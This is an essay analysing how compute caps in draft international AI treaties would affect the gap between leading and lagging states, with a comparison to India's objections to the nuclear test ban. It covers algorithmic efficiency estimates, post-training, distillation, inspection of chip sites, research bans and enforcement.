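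None of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took more than 10^24 FLOP, so all of them would have fit under even the strictest cap in the current drafts. Twelve took more than 10^22 FLOP in total, the level at which the same draft would require approval for a single run. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries, because the chips those countries already have are probably enough for this kind of research. Researchers in China introduced six of the 36 innovations, though he says this share is probably inflated because DeepSeek tends to cite its own work.

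Barnett's totals cover the paper that introduced each method, but not the failed attempts before it or the larger tests after it. The omission could be serious, since most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. However, researchers short of computing would stop unpromising experiments sooner. The computation needed for new methods is also rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, by 2028 the median innovation that needs any significant computation will take about 10^24 FLOP, and a strict cap would start to matter. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to restrict research as well as training, so the finding suits his employer. But he published the full catalogue, so anyone can check the count.

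### Gains that appear only at large scale

Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find an innovation, not how much the innovation helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that a few innovations help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To test which changes explained this gain, researchers removed modern components from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most components gave less than a twofold saving. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer itself, improved efficiency about eightfold in total. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to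 less than a hundredfold.

They explained much of the difference by training models of several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, an older design called the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. If the trend is extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, switching to early transformers cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training data also helps more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct.

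Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones. They also think that limits on computing could slow the discovery of new methods, because a method that would transform a large run may look ordinary in a small test. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments below 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude.

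Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), methods that look best on a small compute budget can turn out worse on a large one, and the need for large experiments has shut out most academics. The paper also found that the early part of a training run predicts the final result quite well, which would let researchers judge a method without finishing the run.

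The results of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible. The transformer took little compute to invent, but much of its value appeared only when developers trained bigger models. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is nearly eighty times the size to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so developers under that cap would keep the gains found in that study. They would lose future methods whose advantage appears only above the cap.

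*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the extreme case in a formula. A model's capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If a cap holds T at 10 and the leader's A is also 10, the leader's new models have a capability of 100. Raising A to 50 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. A laggard with an A of 5 starts at 50 and can still reach 100 by raising A to 10. In this case, the cap stops the leader's new models from improving and lets the laggard catch up with them, though not with older models that the leader trained with a larger T.

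Actual progress probably depends less on scale than that. The same work suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting cap, they would look for methods that work at the permitted size.

### How fast efficiency rises

Estimates of the rise in algorithmic efficiency range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. The lowest, 1.57-fold, comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, for which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of successive years from 2019 to 2025. At the largest size they tried, 10^19 FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12-fold over the whole period and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. The data and designs were public, so a lagging developer could have used all of them. But small models benefit unusually strongly from clean data, and experiments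 of this size miss any gain that appears only at larger scale.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. Other estimates are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, and a guess by Dario Amodei of about fourfold. Epoch AI's more recent best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

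The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, the essay takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, measures how fast the compute needed fell, and averages the results. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests or to have seen the questions in training, and the author accepted both points as important limitations.

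The table shows how long efficiency would take to rise 500-fold at each rate. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, uses 500 times the compute that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow.

| Rise per year | Basis of the estimate | Time to rise 500-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Small experiments with public methods and data | 13.8 years |
| 2.1-fold | Experiments extrapolated to larger runs | 8.4 years |
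| 2.8-fold | Halving of required computation every eight months | 6 years |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 4.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess, with post-training | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | Cheapest model to reach each level of ability | 1.5 years |

The lowest estimate compares models at a fixed size, as a cap would require. Estimates from commercial models may overstate progress under a cap, because some of the measured gain came from developers enlarging their training runs at the same time. But progress can still be fast at a fixed size. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much better model that OpenAI released five years later and trained with about the same amount of computation, and infers a rise of between twofold and fivefold a year. However, the newer model may have learned partly from the output of larger ones, and a cap would stop developers from training new models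 that large. Fourfold a year is a reasonable rate for an illustration, but nobody knows the rate well enough to say within a few years how long a frozen gap would last.

### Post-training

Pre-training produces a model that can continue almost any text, and post-training makes that model useful. Since 2024 the most productive form of post-training has been reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, which teaches models to reason at length before they answer. On three science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models did about as well as ordinary models would have with ten times the pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

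OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best example of a leading company advancing without a larger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept enlarging its models at the old pace. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its predecessor. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training methods could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training methods.

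Leading models also improved faster in this period. Their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

GPT-5 is weaker evidence of what a leader could do under a strict cap. It almost certainly took far more than 10^24 FLOP, so the strictest draft would have forbidden it. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and training also rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller run relied on many more experiments. Part of the gain would also be hard to repeat. Developers had been using about a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, so they could triple post-training while adding little to the total. Epoch AI expected this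 to remain possible for not much more than a year, and expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need a larger run again.

Post-training has already spread well beyond the leading American companies. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, which a thousand chips could complete in about four days. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts this at 3.75 per cent of the pre-training compute. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that lets anyone download its models, reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for its smaller one. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller one's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

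These runs were small, but the strictest rules would still cover them. DeepSeek's run used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the limit on post-training in one of the draft treaties. If Xiaomi paid $2 per chip-hour for chips like the H100 and ran them at only a tenth of their rated speed, its larger run used nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of the other drafts would have allowed both companies' runs.

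The leader still has an advantage, because post-training starts with a pre-trained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that how fast a model improves under reinforcement learning depends mainly on how much data it was pre-trained on, and to a lesser extent on its size. The best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning also rises with total computation. A company that kept a very large model from before the cap could therefore expect more from each permitted hour of post-training than a company starting from a small one. It would also have records of how people had used its models, which show where the models fail.

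Practice problems for reinforcement learning are easier to obtain. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and some of that money goes to outside suppliers. A lagging company could buy from suppliers too, unless a government stopped it.

### Inference compute and tools

A developer can use more inference compute to let a model write a longer chain of reasoning, or to make many separate attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem one time in five, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer about 89 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts help most where someone can recognise the correct answer, for example by running a program or checking a proof, and much less with a business plan. The extra compute also adds to the cost of every use, whereas a company pays for training only once.

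Inference favours whoever has a strong model and many chips. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If one copy needs eight chips, the 100,000 that trained the model could run 12,500 copies at once. Under a training cap, the leader could move its chips from training to inference and keep much of the advantage of having more chips. The United States has many more advanced chips than China, so it would largely keep that part of its lead. Developers could also keep running old models, including those too large to train again under the cap.

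Developers can also give a model tools, such as software for searching the web, running programs or keeping notes. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7 per cent on a very difficult test of expert knowledge when it could use tools, over three points more than without them, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI’s o1 and DeepSeek’s R1 transformed the industry*. The gain is modest, but the test measures only part of what tools are good for. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual improvements made after pre-training, including tools, usually helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

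Tools spread more easily than the other substitutes because they are ordinary software. Many tools are free to download, and a competitor can often see what a tool does and write its own version. If the leader's model is better at using tools, though, copying the software would close only part of the gap.

### AI systems that do research

If AI systems can do AI research, the leader can use its existing models to find the better algorithms, practice problems and tools described above. Barnett warns that models able to automate this research could produce rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A cap on training would not prevent that once such models exist, but it might prevent anyone from training one.

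How far this could go depends on the returns to research. Suppose that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each improvement in the AI systems doing the research leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates without more computing power; if r is below 1, progress slows down. Epoch AI reports estimates both above and below 1, but they are hard to trust because the efficiency gains they are based on came partly from larger training runs rather than from research.

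The formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if new algorithms help only in larger training runs, a thousand automated researchers working under a cap could produce many designs that nobody would be allowed to use. Better data could be a way around this. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Patel and Han, noted that many past improvements in training data look like work that automated researchers could do by trying things and measuring the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow automated progress but not stop it. Epoch AI leans towards a less optimistic view and expects the shortage of computing to be a strong constraint. These arguments rest on models of how research works, since no company has yet handed all of its research over to AI.

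This substitute depends more than any other on what the leader already has. It needs the best available model and many chips to run it, and a company that starts first could use the results to begin the next round sooner. If it works well, a cap would reproduce India's complaint almost exactly, because only states with strong old models could use them to keep improving. If not, the leader's old models will lose their value as ordinary research moves on.

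### How quickly others catch up

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller open models, which anyone can download, have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. Epoch AI reports a similar lag for models that can run on a personal computer. But there was no cap on training during this period, so companies that were behind could enlarge their runs as well as copy better methods. Under a low cap, they could only copy better methods.

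Under limits on training, private know-how might matter more than it does now. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of training compute, shared progress and company-specific advantages. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance, while smaller models depended much more on technique. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one fixed score fell 50-fold, and private methods contributed about as much to this as shared ones.

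A cap would push every new model into the range where technique matters. That would help a company with good private methods, though not necessarily an American one. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its computation as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even among models from the same company, after allowing for release dates, those near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, so a company with good methods does not get the same result every time.

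Some of what looks like good technique may be distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. This takes less computation than training on raw text, because the teacher's answers are already filtered for what matters. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability using 3 per cent of the computation. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

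Distillation brings the laggard closer to the leader but gives it no obvious way to overtake. If the largest model in the world took 10^25 FLOP to train, a model trained on its answers can approach its ability with much less compute, but won't gain the abilities of a larger model that nobody has trained. The laggard also needs access to the leader's model, which the leader can limit by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or keeping its best model for internal use. Even so, a company that sells its model's answers has to show them to customers, and it can't easily tell which customers are collecting them to train another model.

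A lagging developer could also obtain a leading model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so a leading model may well fit on one ordinary disk. A stolen model works as soon as someone runs it, unlike leaked nuclear test data, which experts still have to interpret.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader's best model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the laggard's took 5 × 10^25. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, this tenfold gap in training compute disappears if both have enough chips to train up to the cap.

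If the cap is set at 10^24, a new run is 500 times smaller than the one behind the leader's old model. If efficiency rises fourfold a year and nobody improves the old models, a new run matches the leader's old model when 4^t = 500, which takes about 4.5 years. A laggard that adopts every improvement half a year late needs 5 years. A laggard that copies nothing, and whose own research only doubles efficiency each year, needs 9 years.

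For the first 3.3 years, each side's best model is its old one, and the gap between the two sides stays at exactly tenfold. Then the laggard with the half-year delay trains a new model better than its old one and begins to catch up. By year 4.5, when the leader's new models overtake its old one, the gap has shrunk to twofold, and the delay keeps it there. The laggard that copies nothing falls much further behind. When it matches the leader's old model in year 9, the leader's newest models are worth 500 times as much computation as that old model.

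Distillation could shorten the wait considerably. If a student model needed only 3 per cent of the usual computation, the 500-fold gap would shrink to 15-fold, and the laggard with the half-year delay could close it in about two and a half years. This estimate is optimistic, because DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards and the estimates of annual progress may already include some distillation.

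In practice the leader would keep improving its old model through post-training, tools and more inference, which the analysis so far has left out. The table shows those improvements as equivalent amounts of extra training compute, under the assumption that they work only on the old model.

| Improvement to the leader's old model | Leader's new run matches it after | Laggard's new run, half a year late |
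|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| Tenfold, once, at the start | 6.1 years | 6.6 years |
| Twofold every year | 9 years | 10 years |
| Fourfold every year | Never | Never |

A single tenfold gain, about the size of the one from early reasoning models, adds less than two years. Steady improvement matters far more. If the leader's old model gets twice as good each year and the laggard's doesn't, the gap grows from tenfold to a hundredfold in 3.3 years before it starts to shrink. If the laggard can improve its own old model just as fast, the gap stays at tenfold for over six years and then narrows. A low cap can therefore widen the gap or only freeze it for a while, depending on whether post-training methods spread.

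If a tool or training method helps a small new model as much as a large old one, the leader's old model gains nothing relative to new runs, and the dates go back to 4.5 and 5 years. Evidence that reinforcement learning works better after more pre-training suggests that large old models would keep some advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage would grow every year. One fixed model seems unlikely to keep improving fourfold a year, because the strictest rules would limit its post-training and each extra hour of inference costs money.

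The example also assumes that the cap stays the same and research remains legal. The strictest draft would restrict research that undermines the cap, and some proposals would lower the cap as algorithms improve. Either measure would hold back the new models while leaving the old ones in use, which would prolong the leader's advantage.

A tenfold gap in computation also makes less difference to usefulness than it sounds. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, so the laggard's model makes about 43 per cent more errors than the leader's with a tenfold gap, and 11 per cent more with a twofold one. Few users will care if the leader's model fails at 1 per cent of a set of routine tasks and the laggard's at 1.4 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues show why others might care by contrasting two programmers. One checks the model's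 work every few hours and only wants it to be right, so she soon gains little from having the best model. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, which has no upper limit, and so keeps gaining from better models. A state that wanted AI for school lessons or tax returns could accept a frozen gap much more easily than one competing to build the best cyberweapons.

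## Whether a wider ban would answer the objection

India wanted the test ban to cover every method of developing nuclear weapons, not only explosions. The same demand applied to AI would forbid large training runs and other ways of improving AI systems, including research into better algorithms. The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes close to this, but for a different reason. They would restrict research because a limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and they accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

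### What the 2025 draft would close

Article IV of the draft caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs at 10^23. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the 10^24 cap by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could stop companies from making large modifications.

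Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only methods on an approved list. Under Article V, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s, used efficiently, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

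Article VIII restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over separate sites, advances in chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs. A technical body would decide what states must monitor and what they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal unless it advanced general abilities.

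The table shows what these rules would do to the methods that a plain training cap leaves legal.

| Way of improving AI | What the draft would do | What would stay legal |
|---|---|---|
| Better training algorithms | Prohibit or monitor the research | Research on particular applications |
| Post-training of old models | Forbid runs above 10^23 FLOP | Smaller runs |
| Training on an old model's answers | Apply the ordinary training limits | Runs up to 10^24 FLOP with approved methods |
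| More inference compute | Check that large groups of chips are not training | Running existing models |
| Tools and prompts | Watch for sudden gains | Probably most of them |
| AI systems that do research | Restrict the same research as for people | Running the models that might do it |
| Better chips | Restrict design and manufacturing research | Making existing designs under supervision |

This is much wider than India's proposal of June 1995, which would have left computer simulation legal. But the draft still has gaps. The commentary on Article VIII extends the ban to better algorithms for running models, while the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques such as prompting, which do not change a model's parameters. The articles also don't specify whether several smaller post-training runs on one model count as a single run. If each run counts separately, a developer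 could get around the limit by training in instalments.

### The models that already exist

The biggest remaining advantage is the use of models trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues deliberately keep this legal so that people can keep benefiting from AI and governments will find the agreement easier to accept. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating a superintelligence. That judgement may not last, since Barnett describes AI companies in 2026 as racing to automate AI research.

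The draft does limit how far the leader can improve an old model. An extra 10^23 FLOP is about 2.5 per cent of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 but 0.02 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4, so the rule allows the laggard a larger proportional increase. If everyone obeyed it, the gap would be much less likely to widen.

A wider ban would answer the part of India's complaint about leaders who keep improving, but it would also take away the main way for those behind to catch up. If a ban on research cut the yearly rise in efficiency from fourfold to 1.2-fold, new models would need 34 years instead of 4.5 to match an old one trained with 500 times as much computation.

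An agreement could in theory remove the old advantage by requiring developers to delete their largest models. Barnett explains that nobody could verify this, because developers routinely make many copies of a model on different chips during training and save intermediate versions. One hidden copy would defeat the rule. A demand that the nuclear powers destroy their old test data would have been hard to verify for the same reason.

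### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: checking that declared sites comply, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the permitted size shrinks. The table's descriptions of what outsiders could find come from their analysis. The times assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

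| H100s at the site | How easily outsiders could find it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily, and it would be difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hid it on purpose | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | With difficulty, since its cooling equipment resembles a hospital's | 29 days | 80 years |
| 100 | Hardly at all, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

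Large sites stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that set out to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain unaccounted for.

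A high cap is therefore much easier to police than a low one. A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could break the 10^24 limit in a month, but would need a lifetime to break a limit of 10^27. The draft's lower thresholds would be even harder to police, because inspectors would have to account for sites of 17 chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version that drew the line at eight chips, Scher (2025) was confident about finding big data centres but unsure about small ones.

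A high cap would become harder to police if it were meant to hold AI's abilities constant, because it would have to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency rose threefold a year, a government would have to cut a cap of 10^27 FLOP to 10^24 in a little over six years. At the highest estimate, a sixtyfold rise each year, it would have to do so in less than two. A 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip after three years of threefold progress. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

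Developers might also split a large training run between sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could do this, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

Tracking new chips is easier, because a handful of companies make the essential parts. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. This favors starting early, before many more chips have spread.

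### What inspectors would have to see

Inspectors could begin at declared sites with simple methods, such as counting chips and installing cameras. Telling what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could distinguish training from other work by power use alone if a government were trying to deceive them. One promising method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions, but it could not exchange data with other groups fast enough for efficient joint training. Most of the more sophisticated methods need years of development, though governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. If no other method worked, the owner could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were off.

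More access also makes spying easier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how a monitor checking the size of a training run might also learn which sites do military work and how a company organises its most valuable process. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand further access. The 1963 dispute over the number of inspections had the same cause. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because a rival could use it to extract secrets from records that looked harmless when inspectors collected them.

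Under the 2025 draft, lagging states would bear more of this intrusion. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with the United States and China, but not with other members. Inspecting a suspected site would require the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would consist of those two countries. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which no other state could do. The two could still monitor each other through their own intelligence services, but this would give other states no protection.

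### Whether anyone could enforce a ban on research

Research is harder to detect than even a small cluster. In the nuclear negotiations, the treaty's defenders made a similar argument against banning laboratory work, and it is stronger for an idea that a researcher can test on a few chips or work out on paper. Article IX of the draft relies mainly on monitoring people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research.

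How practical it is to verify a ban on AI research depends on how many people need to be watched. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher called verifying the ban one of the weak points in the plan. Barnett adds that a government may refuse inspectors access to a secret programme, that researchers can move to uncooperative countries, and that watching people will achieve little once AI systems can do the research themselves.

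The draft makes secret research harder to exploit. Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, so anyone cheating would need hidden chips as well as a new idea. A government that tried to recruit several leading researchers at once would also risk attracting attention.

A research ban that stopped only public work might be worse for lagging states than no research ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, which are the easiest parts to control. But developers without large budgets learn better methods from published research, so if publication stopped while the leading countries continued to work in secret, lagging states would lose their main source of new methods. China and the United States already have many of the best researchers and large classified institutions, so they could probably hide such work more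 easily than a country starting from little.

A narrow limit on very large runs is easier to check, at least for some years, but it still permits the kind of substitutes India complained about. A wide limit formally treats everyone alike, but it is fair only if everyone complies, which nobody can confirm. A lagging state that doubts its rivals' honesty may well be better off with the narrow limit, particularly if the cap is high enough to let it catch up.

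### A commitment to an end state

India also wanted the test ban tied to a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent in an AI agreement would be a statement of what the limit is for and what would end it.

The 2025 draft aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence under present conditions, but its duration is unlimited and its articles set no conditions for lifting the limits. In the accompanying discussion, Scher and colleagues suggest some, including several years of success in alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a single development project under worldwide monitoring.

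Writing conditions for lifting the limit into the treaty would reassure a lagging state that it was accepting a pause rather than a permanently lower rank. It would also make it harder for the leaders to keep the limit for commercial reasons after the danger had passed. But nobody yet knows what would count as proof of safety, and a fixed end date would encourage states to stockpile chips for a race when the limit expired. A commitment to conditions without a date seems more workable, and it is close to what Ghose asked for in August 1996.

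The end state India wanted would have removed the nuclear powers' advantage, because they would have had to give up their weapons. Lifting a cap on AI training would restore the AI leaders' advantage if they still had the most chips. A joint project could avoid this. Scher and colleagues mention joint development as an alternative to their own plan, citing a multinational consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023.

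The draft provides for a review conference after three years, rather than ten as in the test ban treaty, and every three years after that. All members would be invited. A short interval suits a technology that changes quickly, and it would give lagging states a regular occasion to object. However, only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, and it would not have to adopt other members' recommendations.

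A stronger rule would let the limit lapse unless members renewed it, much as Indonesia proposed for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. That would give weaker states real bargaining power, but it would also let a group of dissatisfied states, or a leading state that thought it could win a race, end a limit that protected everyone else.

### Shared benefits as compensation

In his talk, Scher described access to civil nuclear power as a kind of compensation for states that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The AI draft offers members something comparable, since they could own and operate AI chips under supervision, and chip sales between members would normally be approved. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. Even between members, sales of that equipment would need the Council's unanimous consent, so a lagging state could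 not count on building its own chip industry.

This is modest compensation, because most countries can already buy chips and use AI services. Under the draft, members would get access to someone else's model, including the leaders' old ones, only if the owner agreed. But its suggested steps towards a full agreement include pooling resources, so that countries could benefit from AI without each running a complete programme.

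Sharing the old models would be the most direct answer to a frozen gap. Developers cannot prove that they have deleted a model, but they can easily copy it for a lagging state, which could then use what it is forbidden to train. But copies are almost impossible to recall. A recipient could run or modify a model for cyberattacks, and companies would lose a valuable secret. Sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest open models, so anyone with that many chips could run such a model without declaring the site.

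The leaders could instead provide access through data centres they control. That would protect the models better, but the leaders could withdraw access during a dispute. A guarantee of continued access would make the offer more valuable to a lagging state, but that state would struggle to enforce it against the country that owned the machines.

### Consent and the power to coerce

India's other demand was that states consent without coercion. The 2025 draft does not list required members, as Article XIV of the test ban treaty does, or set the number of states that must join before it takes effect. But Scher and colleagues consider American and Chinese participation indispensable and expect most other states to follow.

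There is a good argument for starting an agreement with only the United States and China. The 44-state rule has kept the test ban out of force for thirty years, and an AI limit that required every country with relevant chips to join first could be held up in the same way. The two countries could also begin at once with the largest developers. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that if only these two stopped, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years. Each might refuse to start without some assurance about other countries, much as Pakistan refused to give up testing while India remained free to test.

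The draft deals with this through pressure on outsiders. Members could withhold chips, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities they believed were being used to develop superintelligence. A member could leave with a year's notice but would have to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face attack if others found credible evidence of forbidden development.

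If superintelligence would threaten everyone, consent alone may not be enough, because one country's refusal could endanger people who had no say in it. Scher and colleagues include the use of force in the text so that states know the consequences in advance and so that rules, such as a ban on annexing territory, guard against abuse. They rely on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, though many governments dispute that this right covers attacks made before a danger has arrived.

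A government that does not share this fear would see two countries threatening to bomb its data centres while keeping their own most powerful models. India's complaint about coercion was legally weak in 1996, but it would be strong against the AI draft. Coercion might also make enforcement harder, because inspectors depend on cooperation and a government that joined under threat would have more reason to hide chips.

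Giving lagging states seats on the Executive Council would let them help decide on inspections, thresholds and the use of force. The draft allows the Council to expand but requires it to decide by consensus, so each new member would gain a veto. Majority voting would avoid these added vetoes, but the United States and China would be unlikely to accept it on questions about their own security.

Daley considers a less demanding agreement, in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor them. He expects both to be interested only if neither believes that a small lead would bring lasting dominance. If a lead could be decisive, the laggard might welcome the warning, but the leader would have no reason to give it. The agreement would also let either country, including the leader, train as large a model as it liked,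 provided it gave notice.
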